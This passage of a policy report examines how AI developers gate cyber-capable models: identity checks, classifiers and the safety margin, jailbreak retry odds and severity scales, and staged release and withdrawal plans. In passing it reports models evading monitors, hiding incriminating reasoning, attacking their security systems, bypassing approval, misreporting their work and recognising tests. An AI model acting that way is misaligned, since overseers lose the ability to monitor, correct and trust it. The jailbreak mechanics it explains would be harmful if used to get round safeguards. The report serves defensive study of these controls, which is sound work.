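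3. She verifies her identity. OpenAI refuses anyone under 18.
4. She selects the key or keys she will use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI decides whether to approve her, considering the risk and the intended use as well as her identity.

Identity checks establish who opened an account, but not who is using it today. A security key helps by keeping out a thief who has only the password, although the owner could still lend someone her key.

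Organisations apply separately and may have to describe their security work. OpenAI's published steps do not include checking that applicants have permission to test their targets, so a professional tester with a private grudge could pass. Some controls after approval reduce this risk. For example, organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API can send requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

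Developers also make mistakes when verifying users. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back. A security researcher could lose the model during an investigation without having broken any rule.

### Resellers and other intermediaries

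A developer can run these checks only on customers it deals with directly. When a company rents a model through a cloud provider and builds it into its own software, the developer may see requests from a single account without knowing who sent them.

Developers deal with this mainly by contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to follow the company's rules on supported regions, as do its terms for customers of Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024). These terms give Anthropic grounds to act against a customer that breaks the rules, but Anthropic still has to find out about the violation.

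OpenAI is more cautious with its cyber models. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reported that access through third-party platforms might come with limits, because OpenAI can see less directly there about the user, the environment and the purpose. By November 2026 OpenAI offered both Daybreak tiers through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, but listed only GPT-5.6 models there. It also forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for outside users.

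The employer often knows far more about a user than the developer does. It may already know an employee's nationality from checking her right to work. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which staff, contractors and affiliates can reach a restricted model, including through coding tools and automated workflows. Some of these tools and workflows switch to the newest model by default, so a salesperson in Munich could be using a restricted model without knowing it.

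A developer could ask resellers to attach a coded identifier to each end user's requests. The developer could then block one person without learning her name or cutting off her whole company. The reseller would still have to check each user's identity properly. For the most dangerous capabilities, dealing directly with the user's organisation is safer.

### Fraudulent accounts

People who do not qualify for access can open accounts with false details or buy access from someone who does. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and its figures cover only the accounts it found.

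The campaign averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. A developer that examines accounts one at a time may therefore miss such a campaign. It also has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or very similar requests.

Limits on how often someone can use an ID make fraud more expensive. When OpenAI introduced organisation verification in 2025, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation. If every account needed verification, 24,000 accounts would require 24,000 people's documents. A well-funded buyer could still pay people to use their identities. The limit also inconveniences legitimate users, such as a consultant who runs two companies.

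Developers also close existing accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that the company bans accounts created from unsupported locations. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals cover all kinds of violation, and the increase could come from more abuse, more users or better detection, so it doesn't measure how many people evade the regional rules.

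### Why most rejections can be wrong

Even an accurate check can reject far more honest people than malicious ones, because honest applicants are so much more common. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 0.1 per cent of them are malicious. A check that catches 95 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the rest would reject 950 malicious people and 19,980 honest ones.

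| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rejected | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Admitted | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 rejections (4.5 per cent) are correct, so someone who fails the check is probably honest. The check is still useful because it reduces the share of malicious users from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 20,000 of those admitted.

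Catching more malicious applicants would barely change the share of rejections that are correct. If the check caught 99 per cent of them, that share would be 4.7 per cent. Reducing the rate of wrongful rejections from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would raise it to 32 per cent.

A failed check should therefore harm the applicant as little as possible. OpenAI sensibly lets people who fail organisation verification keep the access they already had. If a developer banned everyone who failed the check in the example, it would ban 21 honest people for every malicious one.

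Giving everyone who is rejected a second attempt would cut wrongful rejections from 19,980 to about 400, if the errors in the two attempts were independent. It would also raise the number of malicious users admitted from 50 to about 98. That tradeoff is good for an ordinary chat product but perhaps bad for a model that can write exploits.

In practice, errors are often not independent. A blurred photograph may come out better the second time, but a refugee without an accepted document will fail every time and needs a person who can consider other evidence. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets users who have run out of attempts contact the company, and its staff can look at Persona's records when they review an appeal.

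Published appeal figures are a poor guide to how often developers ban users by mistake. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. For the same months of 2025, a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, cites company figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successes. About 3 to 4 per cent of appeals succeeded in each period. But there was about one appeal for every 30 bans, and the figures don't show how many of those who didn't appeal were honest users who gave up and how many were fraudsters who opened another account.

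Strict checks make the most sense for small tiers where malicious applicants are more common or could do more damage. Suppose 2,000 people apply to use a model for writing exploits, and 5 per cent are malicious. The same check would reject 95 malicious applicants and 38 legitimate ones, so 71 per cent of rejections would be correct. Staff could also review all 133 rejections by hand, which would be far harder with 20,930.

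### Privacy and discrimination

Identity checks require honest users to hand over sensitive data to guard against misuse by others. If facial data is stolen, a user can't replace it as she would a password. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* highlighted the facial data, and TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users feared Anthropic would use their data for other purposes.

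Anthropic replies that it does not train models on identity data, that Persona holds the images, and that contracts limit what Persona may do with them. These measures reduce the risk, but a breach at Persona would still expose users. Anthropic's privacy policy also lets the company share personal data with authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for example to comply with the law or prevent serious harm.

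Anthropic already uses a less intrusive method to check age. Another company, Yoti, examines the selfie or ID, deletes it and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. A developer could use the same method to check that an ID comes from a supported country. But staff would then have no images to review if the user appealed, and one person could more easily verify many accounts. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the images once the appeal period ends and keep only a code that reveals whether someone uses the same document again.

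Rules based on country and ownership also exclude people because of what their governments might do. Anthropic accepts that individuals at a company may not want to help the company's government, but argues that the company may find it hard to refuse. This is a good reason to keep a dangerous capability from the company, but a weaker reason to stop staff at an Irish subsidiary from using a chatbot to write letters. However, Anthropic also worries about rivals training models on its models' outputs, and ordinary answers can be useful for that.

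Rules based on nationality are the hardest to defend, because few people can easily change their nationality and it is poor evidence of whether someone will misuse a model. A developer should avoid such rules unless the law requires them, and even then another country's law may forbid them. Checking what a user plans to do and whether they have permission to do it addresses the danger more directly.

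Identity checks can also discriminate by accident, for example if face-matching software wrongly rejects people from one ethnic group more often than others. The developer can test the software on volunteers from different groups before using it, and offer anyone who fails the face match another way to verify their identity, such as a video call with a reviewer.

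## Matching safeguards to each mode of access

After checking who a user is, the developer has to make the model behave as that user's tier requires. Developers mostly do this by running one model behind several layers of safeguards and varying some of them by tier. Any single layer will sometimes fail, so developers rely on the combination.

### Six layers

The first layer is refusal training, which builds refusals into the model's weights. Every customer therefore gets them, and the developer cannot simply switch them off for one account, as OpenAI's results for Daybreak Blue showed.

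The second layer consists of classifiers. According to SC Media, Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers on "violative cyber exchanges" and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. Because a classifier is separate from the model, the developer can turn one off for a vetted customer and leave the others on. The effect can be large. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* cites Anthropic's results on a test of exploiting Firefox flaws, in which Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4 per cent of the time and Fable 5 never did.

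The third layer is a fallback model that answers blocked requests. Anthropic reports in the model's system card (its published safety assessment) that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 takes them over. The score of zero probably excludes the fallback's answers, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. The fallback gives honest users a usable answer without giving intruders more than Opus 4.8 already offers the public. Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still uses Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

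The other layers work more slowly. Data retention means keeping requests and answers for a fixed period. Automated monitoring searches those records for patterns across sessions and accounts, and can reveal misuse by people whose individual requests looked harmless. The developer can remove access by closing an account, or take a smaller step such as cancelling one stolen login.

### The safety margin

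Before setting a classifier, the developer has to decide what it should block. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four classes of cyber request that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
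| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is a false alarm |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

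Suppose a classifier rates requests from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly dangerous), and a narrow jailbreak lowers a request's rating by 30 points. If the developer blocks everything rated 60 or above, a dangerous request that should be rated 80 will be rated 50 and pass. If the developer adds a margin by lowering the threshold to 20, the same request will be blocked. The jailbreak will then work only for requests that should be rated below 50, which are ambiguous at worst. The margin would not stop a universal jailbreak, because that would make even the most dangerous requests look safe.

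Anthropic argued in June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then had reached only the margin. Still, before restoring the model, it trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report that led to the government's order. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

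Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objected that the new classifier leaves the capability in the model and does nothing about undiscovered techniques. The objection is correct, so the 99 per cent figure does not show how well Fable 5 would resist a new attack.

Broader tests are more informative. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a July search using basic, publicly documented attacks found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 each, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

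### The cost of false alarms

Much of the burden of a wide margin falls on honest users. Anthropic acknowledged that the June classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When a programmer's request to Fable 5 triggers the classifier, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it may be too weak for the task.

Classifiers also need computing power. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that an early version Anthropic tested in 2025 added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of requests refused. Those figures are for an older model and a narrower set of dangers, so Fable 5's could be quite different.

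Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says that users of its coding tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards. Help Net Security reported in November that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60 per cent and biology blocks down about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, but all of these measurements are its own.

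The September improvement came partly from looser rules. Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though it still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing. Requests that were once correctly blocked could therefore be allowed without the classifier becoming any more accurate. When a developer announces fewer blocks, customers should ask how much of the drop comes from better detection and how much from looser rules.

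### Why one check per request is not enough

A filter that blocks 99 per cent of attempts sounds reliable, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

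Raising the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from about 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Limiting the number of attempts can help just as much. If the developer keeps the 99 per cent filter but closes an account after 10 blocked requests, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of success before losing the account, and would need ten accounts to get back to 63 per cent. Identity checks make those accounts harder to obtain.

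Flagging accounts by their number of blocked requests would also flag honest users. If classifiers intervened in 5 per cent of sessions, the upper limit for Fable 5 at launch, a programmer with 200 sessions a month would trigger about ten interventions without doing anything wrong. The monitoring system therefore has to consider what the classifiers blocked. Ten requests for ransomware justify closing an account, but if the blocked requests were for debugging, the classifier probably needs work.

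Real attempts are not independent. If a filter reliably recognises a request, sending it 100 times may be no more effective than sending it once, and the 63 per cent figure would be far too high. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, which would make the figure too low. The figure illustrates the danger of unlimited attempts and is not an estimate for any actual model.

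An attacker may also need to pass the filter more than once to complete an attack. Suppose an attack needs three separate answers from the model, and the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of getting each one within 100 independent attempts. The chance of getting all three is 0.63³, or about 25 per cent. A jailbreak that works on many kinds of task removes much of this protection, because the attacker can reuse it for each answer.

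### Thirty days of customer data

The developer can detect repeated attempts only if it has a record of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping 30 days of requests and answers from Fable, Mythos and future models with similar capabilities. It adds that larger operations, such as espionage campaigns, may become visible only across many requests.

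The rule changed little for people on consumer plans, whose data Anthropic already kept. It mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no requests or answers. A bank or law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their information. It would have to break or renegotiate that promise to use Fable 5 for the affected work, or else keep that work on an older model.

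By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Many regulated companies still objected to the retention requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default in November, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the company's September response. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but the classifiers stay on and Anthropic can withdraw the exception if customers misuse it.

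The exception is meant to last until those customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes this scheme, in which Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse but send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well against a thief using a stolen login or an employee acting alone. It is weaker if the customer's management is responsible, because the warning would go to the people misusing the model.

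OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead proposes that automated systems examine related interactions and report only the category and severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI. OpenAI could then act against the account without seeing the content, which the customer could choose to share in an appeal. This would alert OpenAI to a malicious customer but make it harder for its staff to recognise a false alarm. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers when Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on it in August.

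### APIs, resellers and agents

Most of the layers can survive in any mode of access where the developer or its partner runs the model, but some become weaker.

| Layer | Direct API | Cloud reseller | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Survives | Survives | Survives, but web pages and files may contain hidden instructions |
| Classifiers | Survive | Survive if the contract and technical set-up require them | Survive, but a harmful plan may consist of harmless-looking steps |
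| Fallback model | Customer may have to set it up | Customer should check what the reseller supports | Survives, but a weaker model may not finish the task |
| Retention | Developer can keep the records | Reseller may hold the records | Depends on the channel; long tasks create more records |
| Monitoring | Works by account | Harder if many users share one account | Needs to follow the whole task |
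| Removal of access | Developer can act directly | Developer may need the reseller to find the user | Stops further use of the model, but cannot undo earlier actions |

Anthropic applies its retention policy on every platform that offers the covered models, but the data is stored in different places. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud keep the records in their own environments. A Microsoft customer with zero retention needs a separate Azure subscription to use the models. A company that uses several clouds should check each one before promising its clients where their data will be stored.

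The fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but Box says API customers have to configure it. They should test what their software does when a classifier blocks a request, and record which model gave each answer. Otherwise an engineer could mistake a change of model for a fault in her own code.

The fallback is less dependable for agents. In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well models operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the customer worse off than if it had never started. Customers should give agents a way to save their progress and return to a safe state.

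An agent also needs limits on its tools, because it can do damage before anyone notices a suspicious pattern. A customer can restrict it to a test network or require a person to approve risky actions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approval, so approval alone is not a complete safeguard. Withholding a live system's password from an agent is safer than providing it and telling the agent not to use it.

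### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, complains that developers dispute the severity of reports and set their own timetables for fixing them. A shared scale would give both sides a more definite basis for debating severity.

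Anthropic proposed one in June, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a fuller draft in July. The draft uses four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
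- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the provisional level, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a very similar scale. It scores each criterion from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The table shows these scores for two invented findings.

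| Criterion | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: the model finds common flaws and writes crude malware, both of which free tools can already do | 3: the model attacks as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth | 3: it works for two unrelated kinds of task | 3: it works for two unrelated kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3: a novice can use it with little effort | 0: an expert has to guide every step |
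| Discoverability | 3: anyone can look it up | 0: finding it took privileged access and a large budget |
| Simple total | 9 | 6 |

The simple total ranks the findings in the wrong order, because Finding A gives attackers nothing new. Both scales correct for this. Under Anthropic's draft, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring and puts Finding A at level 0. The Forum's scale uses capability gain to limit the effect of the other scores. Finding A still needs attention under the developer's ordinary rules, but Finding B is more urgent.

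The ratings can change even if the model does not. If someone published the technique in Finding B, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 3. If an open-weight model matched the capability, the finding's capability gain would fall to 0. Anthropic illustrates the second change with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before its discovery in 2021 would have been serious, but one that reveals it today would rate zero because every scanner detects it.

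The industry had not settled on either scale by the end of November 2026. The Forum was taking comments on its version until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Anthropic already uses similar language. In Fable 5.1's system card, it reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Until developers agree on a standard, any contract that sets a deadline for fixing a "critical" jailbreak should specify which scale applies and who assigns the score.

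## Writing the deployment plan

Developers usually release a frontier model in stages, because safeguards that work in testing may fail when millions of people use the model. A deployment plan lists the stages in order and states who will have access in each stage, which safeguards will apply, and the earliest date the stage can end. It also states what evidence the developer needs before starting the next stage, who can stop the release, and how the developer will withdraw access.

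Each stage needs a condition, so that the model does not move forward before it is ready, and a date, so that customers are not left waiting indefinitely without knowing why. If the developer does not have evidence by that date that the condition has been met, it should announce a new date and the reason for the delay.

### The five stages

**Internal use.** A model can do damage before it has any customers. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. The head of security should therefore decide when staff may start using a model, and should not report to the people who want to launch it. Before moving to the next stage, the developer needs measurements of what the model can do and evidence that it stays within its instructions.

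OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out an unusually clear stopping rule for this stage. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule is good because doubt leads to a pause, but monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers. To withdraw access, the developer stops the running jobs and cancels staff permissions.

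**Outside testers.** The head of safety testing chooses specialists and government institutes to check the developer's results. They need one version of the model without safeguards, to measure its capabilities, and one with safeguards, to try to break those safeguards. This stage should stop if someone finds a universal jailbreak or steals a tester's login. Logins should expire automatically so nobody has to remember to cancel them.

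**Selected partners.** The manager of the trusted access programme admits organisations that meet the criteria for their tier. A government may also want to influence who is admitted, as the US government did with the preview of GPT-5.6. The developer learns from partners how the model behaves in real work and how often the safeguards obstruct that work. If a partner attacks a system without permission, the developer cancels that partner's special settings and investigates before admitting anyone else.

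The chief executive decides whether to approve general release with safeguards, and should have a written recommendation from the safety staff. The developer can start with a small share of customers and widen access if misuse and false alarms stay below set limits. It should stop the release if it finds a serious jailbreak that it cannot fix quickly. Many customers will already depend on the model at this stage, so withdrawing it requires a replacement.

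**Wider release of gated capabilities.** The developer now considers whether to give more people the capabilities that only partners had before, based mainly on the partners' record and what rival models already offer. Anthropic did this in September, when it let the public use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. The programme manager and the head of security should decide together, and they can reverse the decision by restoring the old safeguard.

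### Planning the withdrawal

The idea of planning withdrawals in advance goes back to 2023. In *Deployment Corrections*, Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked what a developer should do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. They borrowed their answer from cybersecurity teams, which plan their response to break-ins in advance.

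Their measures include blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, switching off a feature, forbidding a use and, at the most drastic, shutting the model down. They advised developers to keep control of access, maintain a team that can carry out these measures, and get customers to agree to them beforehand. The advice applies only to hosted models.

The range of measures is still useful, although it was conceived with much weaker systems in mind. A developer whose only option is a complete shutdown will hesitate to use it because it hurts every customer, but one that can switch off a single tool within minutes can act on weaker evidence.

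### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI sorts its models by risk under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

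On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI was right not to wait for proof, because internal work would have been just as risky while the company ran more tests.

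On 18 August the company disclosed a wider slowdown, prompted partly by the Hugging Face break-in. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the remaining 8.5 per cent is still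 a lot for the classifiers to catch.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems when its assigned task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried this in 56 per cent of tests run without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

The rollout began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would follow "in the coming days". Fortune (2026) reported that the version for those later customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had said that a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber functions first, followed by Daybreak Blue users.

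OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still extended monitoring to every customer task in which Astra uses tools. The overview does not specify how much evasion would have led OpenAI to stop the release.

The process took 27 days from the first warning to the start of the rollout. Customers still found the last few days frustrating, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the staggered release. Safety was one reason for staggering it. Another, a spokesperson told Fortune, was that Astra is a very large model and starting small gave OpenAI time to add computing capacity. A developer should state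 capacity reasons separately from safety reasons, or customers will blame the safeguards for delays caused by a shortage of chips.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less likely to avoid work. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes continued without checking with them, even when using outside tools was risky. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that OpenAI hoped to build later models on the same base.

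Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI announced the cancellation shortly before its developer conference and gave no new release date. The timing was awkward because it left the company with one less product to show, so the cancellation is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop a release at a commercial cost.

OpenAI still has not released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. OpenAI's late-November list of models for Daybreak customers includes GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but not GPT-6.1 Astra. The week before the cancellation became public, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models over a separate incident, and it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

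Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI built a central system called Control Room before expanding staff use of GPT-6.2 in Codex, its programming tool. Control Room monitors the model's tasks and can stop them. OpenAI also tightened the public version's cybersecurity limits so much that it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

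However, GPT-6.2 Astra's reports on its own work omit obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra's do. This resembles one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. The fault may be much milder in the new model, but Jain described GPT-6.1 Astra's shortfall in words and gave no passing score, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard its predecessor failed or OpenAI relaxed it.

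### A plan for Heron

Heron, the invented model from the section on tiers, hacks at an expert level and answers virology questions well. The table gives a possible plan for its release. Wren is the same developer's older, weaker model.

| Stage | Users and minimum time | Condition for moving on | What stops it | How access ends | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal use | 60 staff, 4 weeks | No unauthorised action in 30,000 monitored tasks | An alert that nobody can explain within 30 minutes | Jobs halt and the weights are locked | Karin Holm, head of security |
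| 2. Outside testers | 40 people at 5 organisations, 3 weeks | No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of attempts | A universal jailbreak or a stolen login | Logins expire | Piotr Wrona, head of safety testing |
| 3. Selected partners | 30 security firms and 10 virology laboratories, 6 weeks | Safeguards block under 2% of harmless requests; no confirmed misuse | Use against a target without permission | The partner goes back to Wren | Nadia Osman, trusted access manager |
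| 4. General release | 1% of 5 million customers for a week, 10% for a week, then everyone | Safeguards block under 1% of harmless requests; no serious unauthorised action | A jailbreak rated 3 or 4 on Anthropic's July draft scale, with no fix in 24 hours | Wren answers instead | Tom Pryce, head of operations |
| 5. Wider exploit writing | 2,000 vetted professionals, reviewed every 3 months | Expand if misuse stays at zero or open-weight models catch up | Two confirmed cases of misuse in a quarter | Exploit writing closes; other uses continue | Grace Liddell, head of cyber policy |

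Each of these people can stop a stage alone, because an agent could do a lot of damage before a committee met. Restarting the stage takes two signatures, including one from someone outside the product team. Each person also has a deputy for nights and holidays.

The number of tasks in stage 1 is important because a clean record proves less than it seems to. If nothing goes wrong in n independent tasks, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about:

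3 / n

After 30,000 tasks with no unauthorised actions, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 tasks. If Heron's customers ran 5 million tasks a day, that would mean up to 500 unauthorised actions daily.

Releasing the model to 1 per cent of customers first gives much better evidence. They would run 350,000 tasks in a week, and if none went wrong, the upper limit on failures at full scale would fall to about 43 a day. A week without failures among 10 per cent of customers would reduce it to about 4. The developer can then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

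The calculation assumes that the monitors catch every failure and that later customers use the model as the first ones did. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. That last assumption is getting weaker, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Small-scale ordinary use is therefore better evidence than another round of laboratory tests.

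### How plans go wrong

**A stage has no exit condition.** In its 1 September post, OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue users would get Astra for advanced defensive work after the first testers, but gave no date or condition. In late November, customers with Blue alone still had the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. There may be a good reason for this, but a security team planning around the promise could not have known how long to wait.

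A stage can also continue because nobody has the job of ending it. To prevent this, the plan can set a review date on which a named person must widen the stage, close it or explain in writing why it should continue.

**The threshold changes after the result.** A developer that has spent months on a model will be tempted to accept a near miss. It can do this without changing the pass mark, by changing the test or how it describes the result. For example, the blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that on the day GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI softened its wording about AI self-improvement from something that was coming to something that might happen one day.

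OpenAI handled Astra's cyber threshold better. On 1 September it used the same definition of Critical, word for word, that it had published on 7 August, before it knew whether Astra met it. But its condition for release was that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, which is so vague that almost any result can meet it.

If a threshold is wrong, the developer should publish the result under both the old and the new threshold, and have someone outside the launch team approve the change. It should apply a looser threshold only to the next model.

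**Cloud channels can launch at different times.** Developers often sell the same model through their own API and several cloud companies, each with its own launch process. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised to release the model through its API and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in the days after the post. A later copy of the post also lists Microsoft Azure. AWS announced general availability later in September in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A customer that relied on the first version of OpenAI's post could have concluded that Azure would not get the model.

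Delays are more dangerous when the developer is withdrawing a model. If the developer closes its own API at noon and a reseller doesn't close its access until the next morning, an attacker has most of a day to move to the reseller. The plan should therefore list every channel separately, with a contact who can close it at any hour and a contractual time limit for doing so. The developer should practise a withdrawal with each reseller before the general release.

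**API customers have no fallback.** OpenAI warned in September that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work with Astra. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for API customers the task stops. A company that has automated its invoices through the API could find them half finished.

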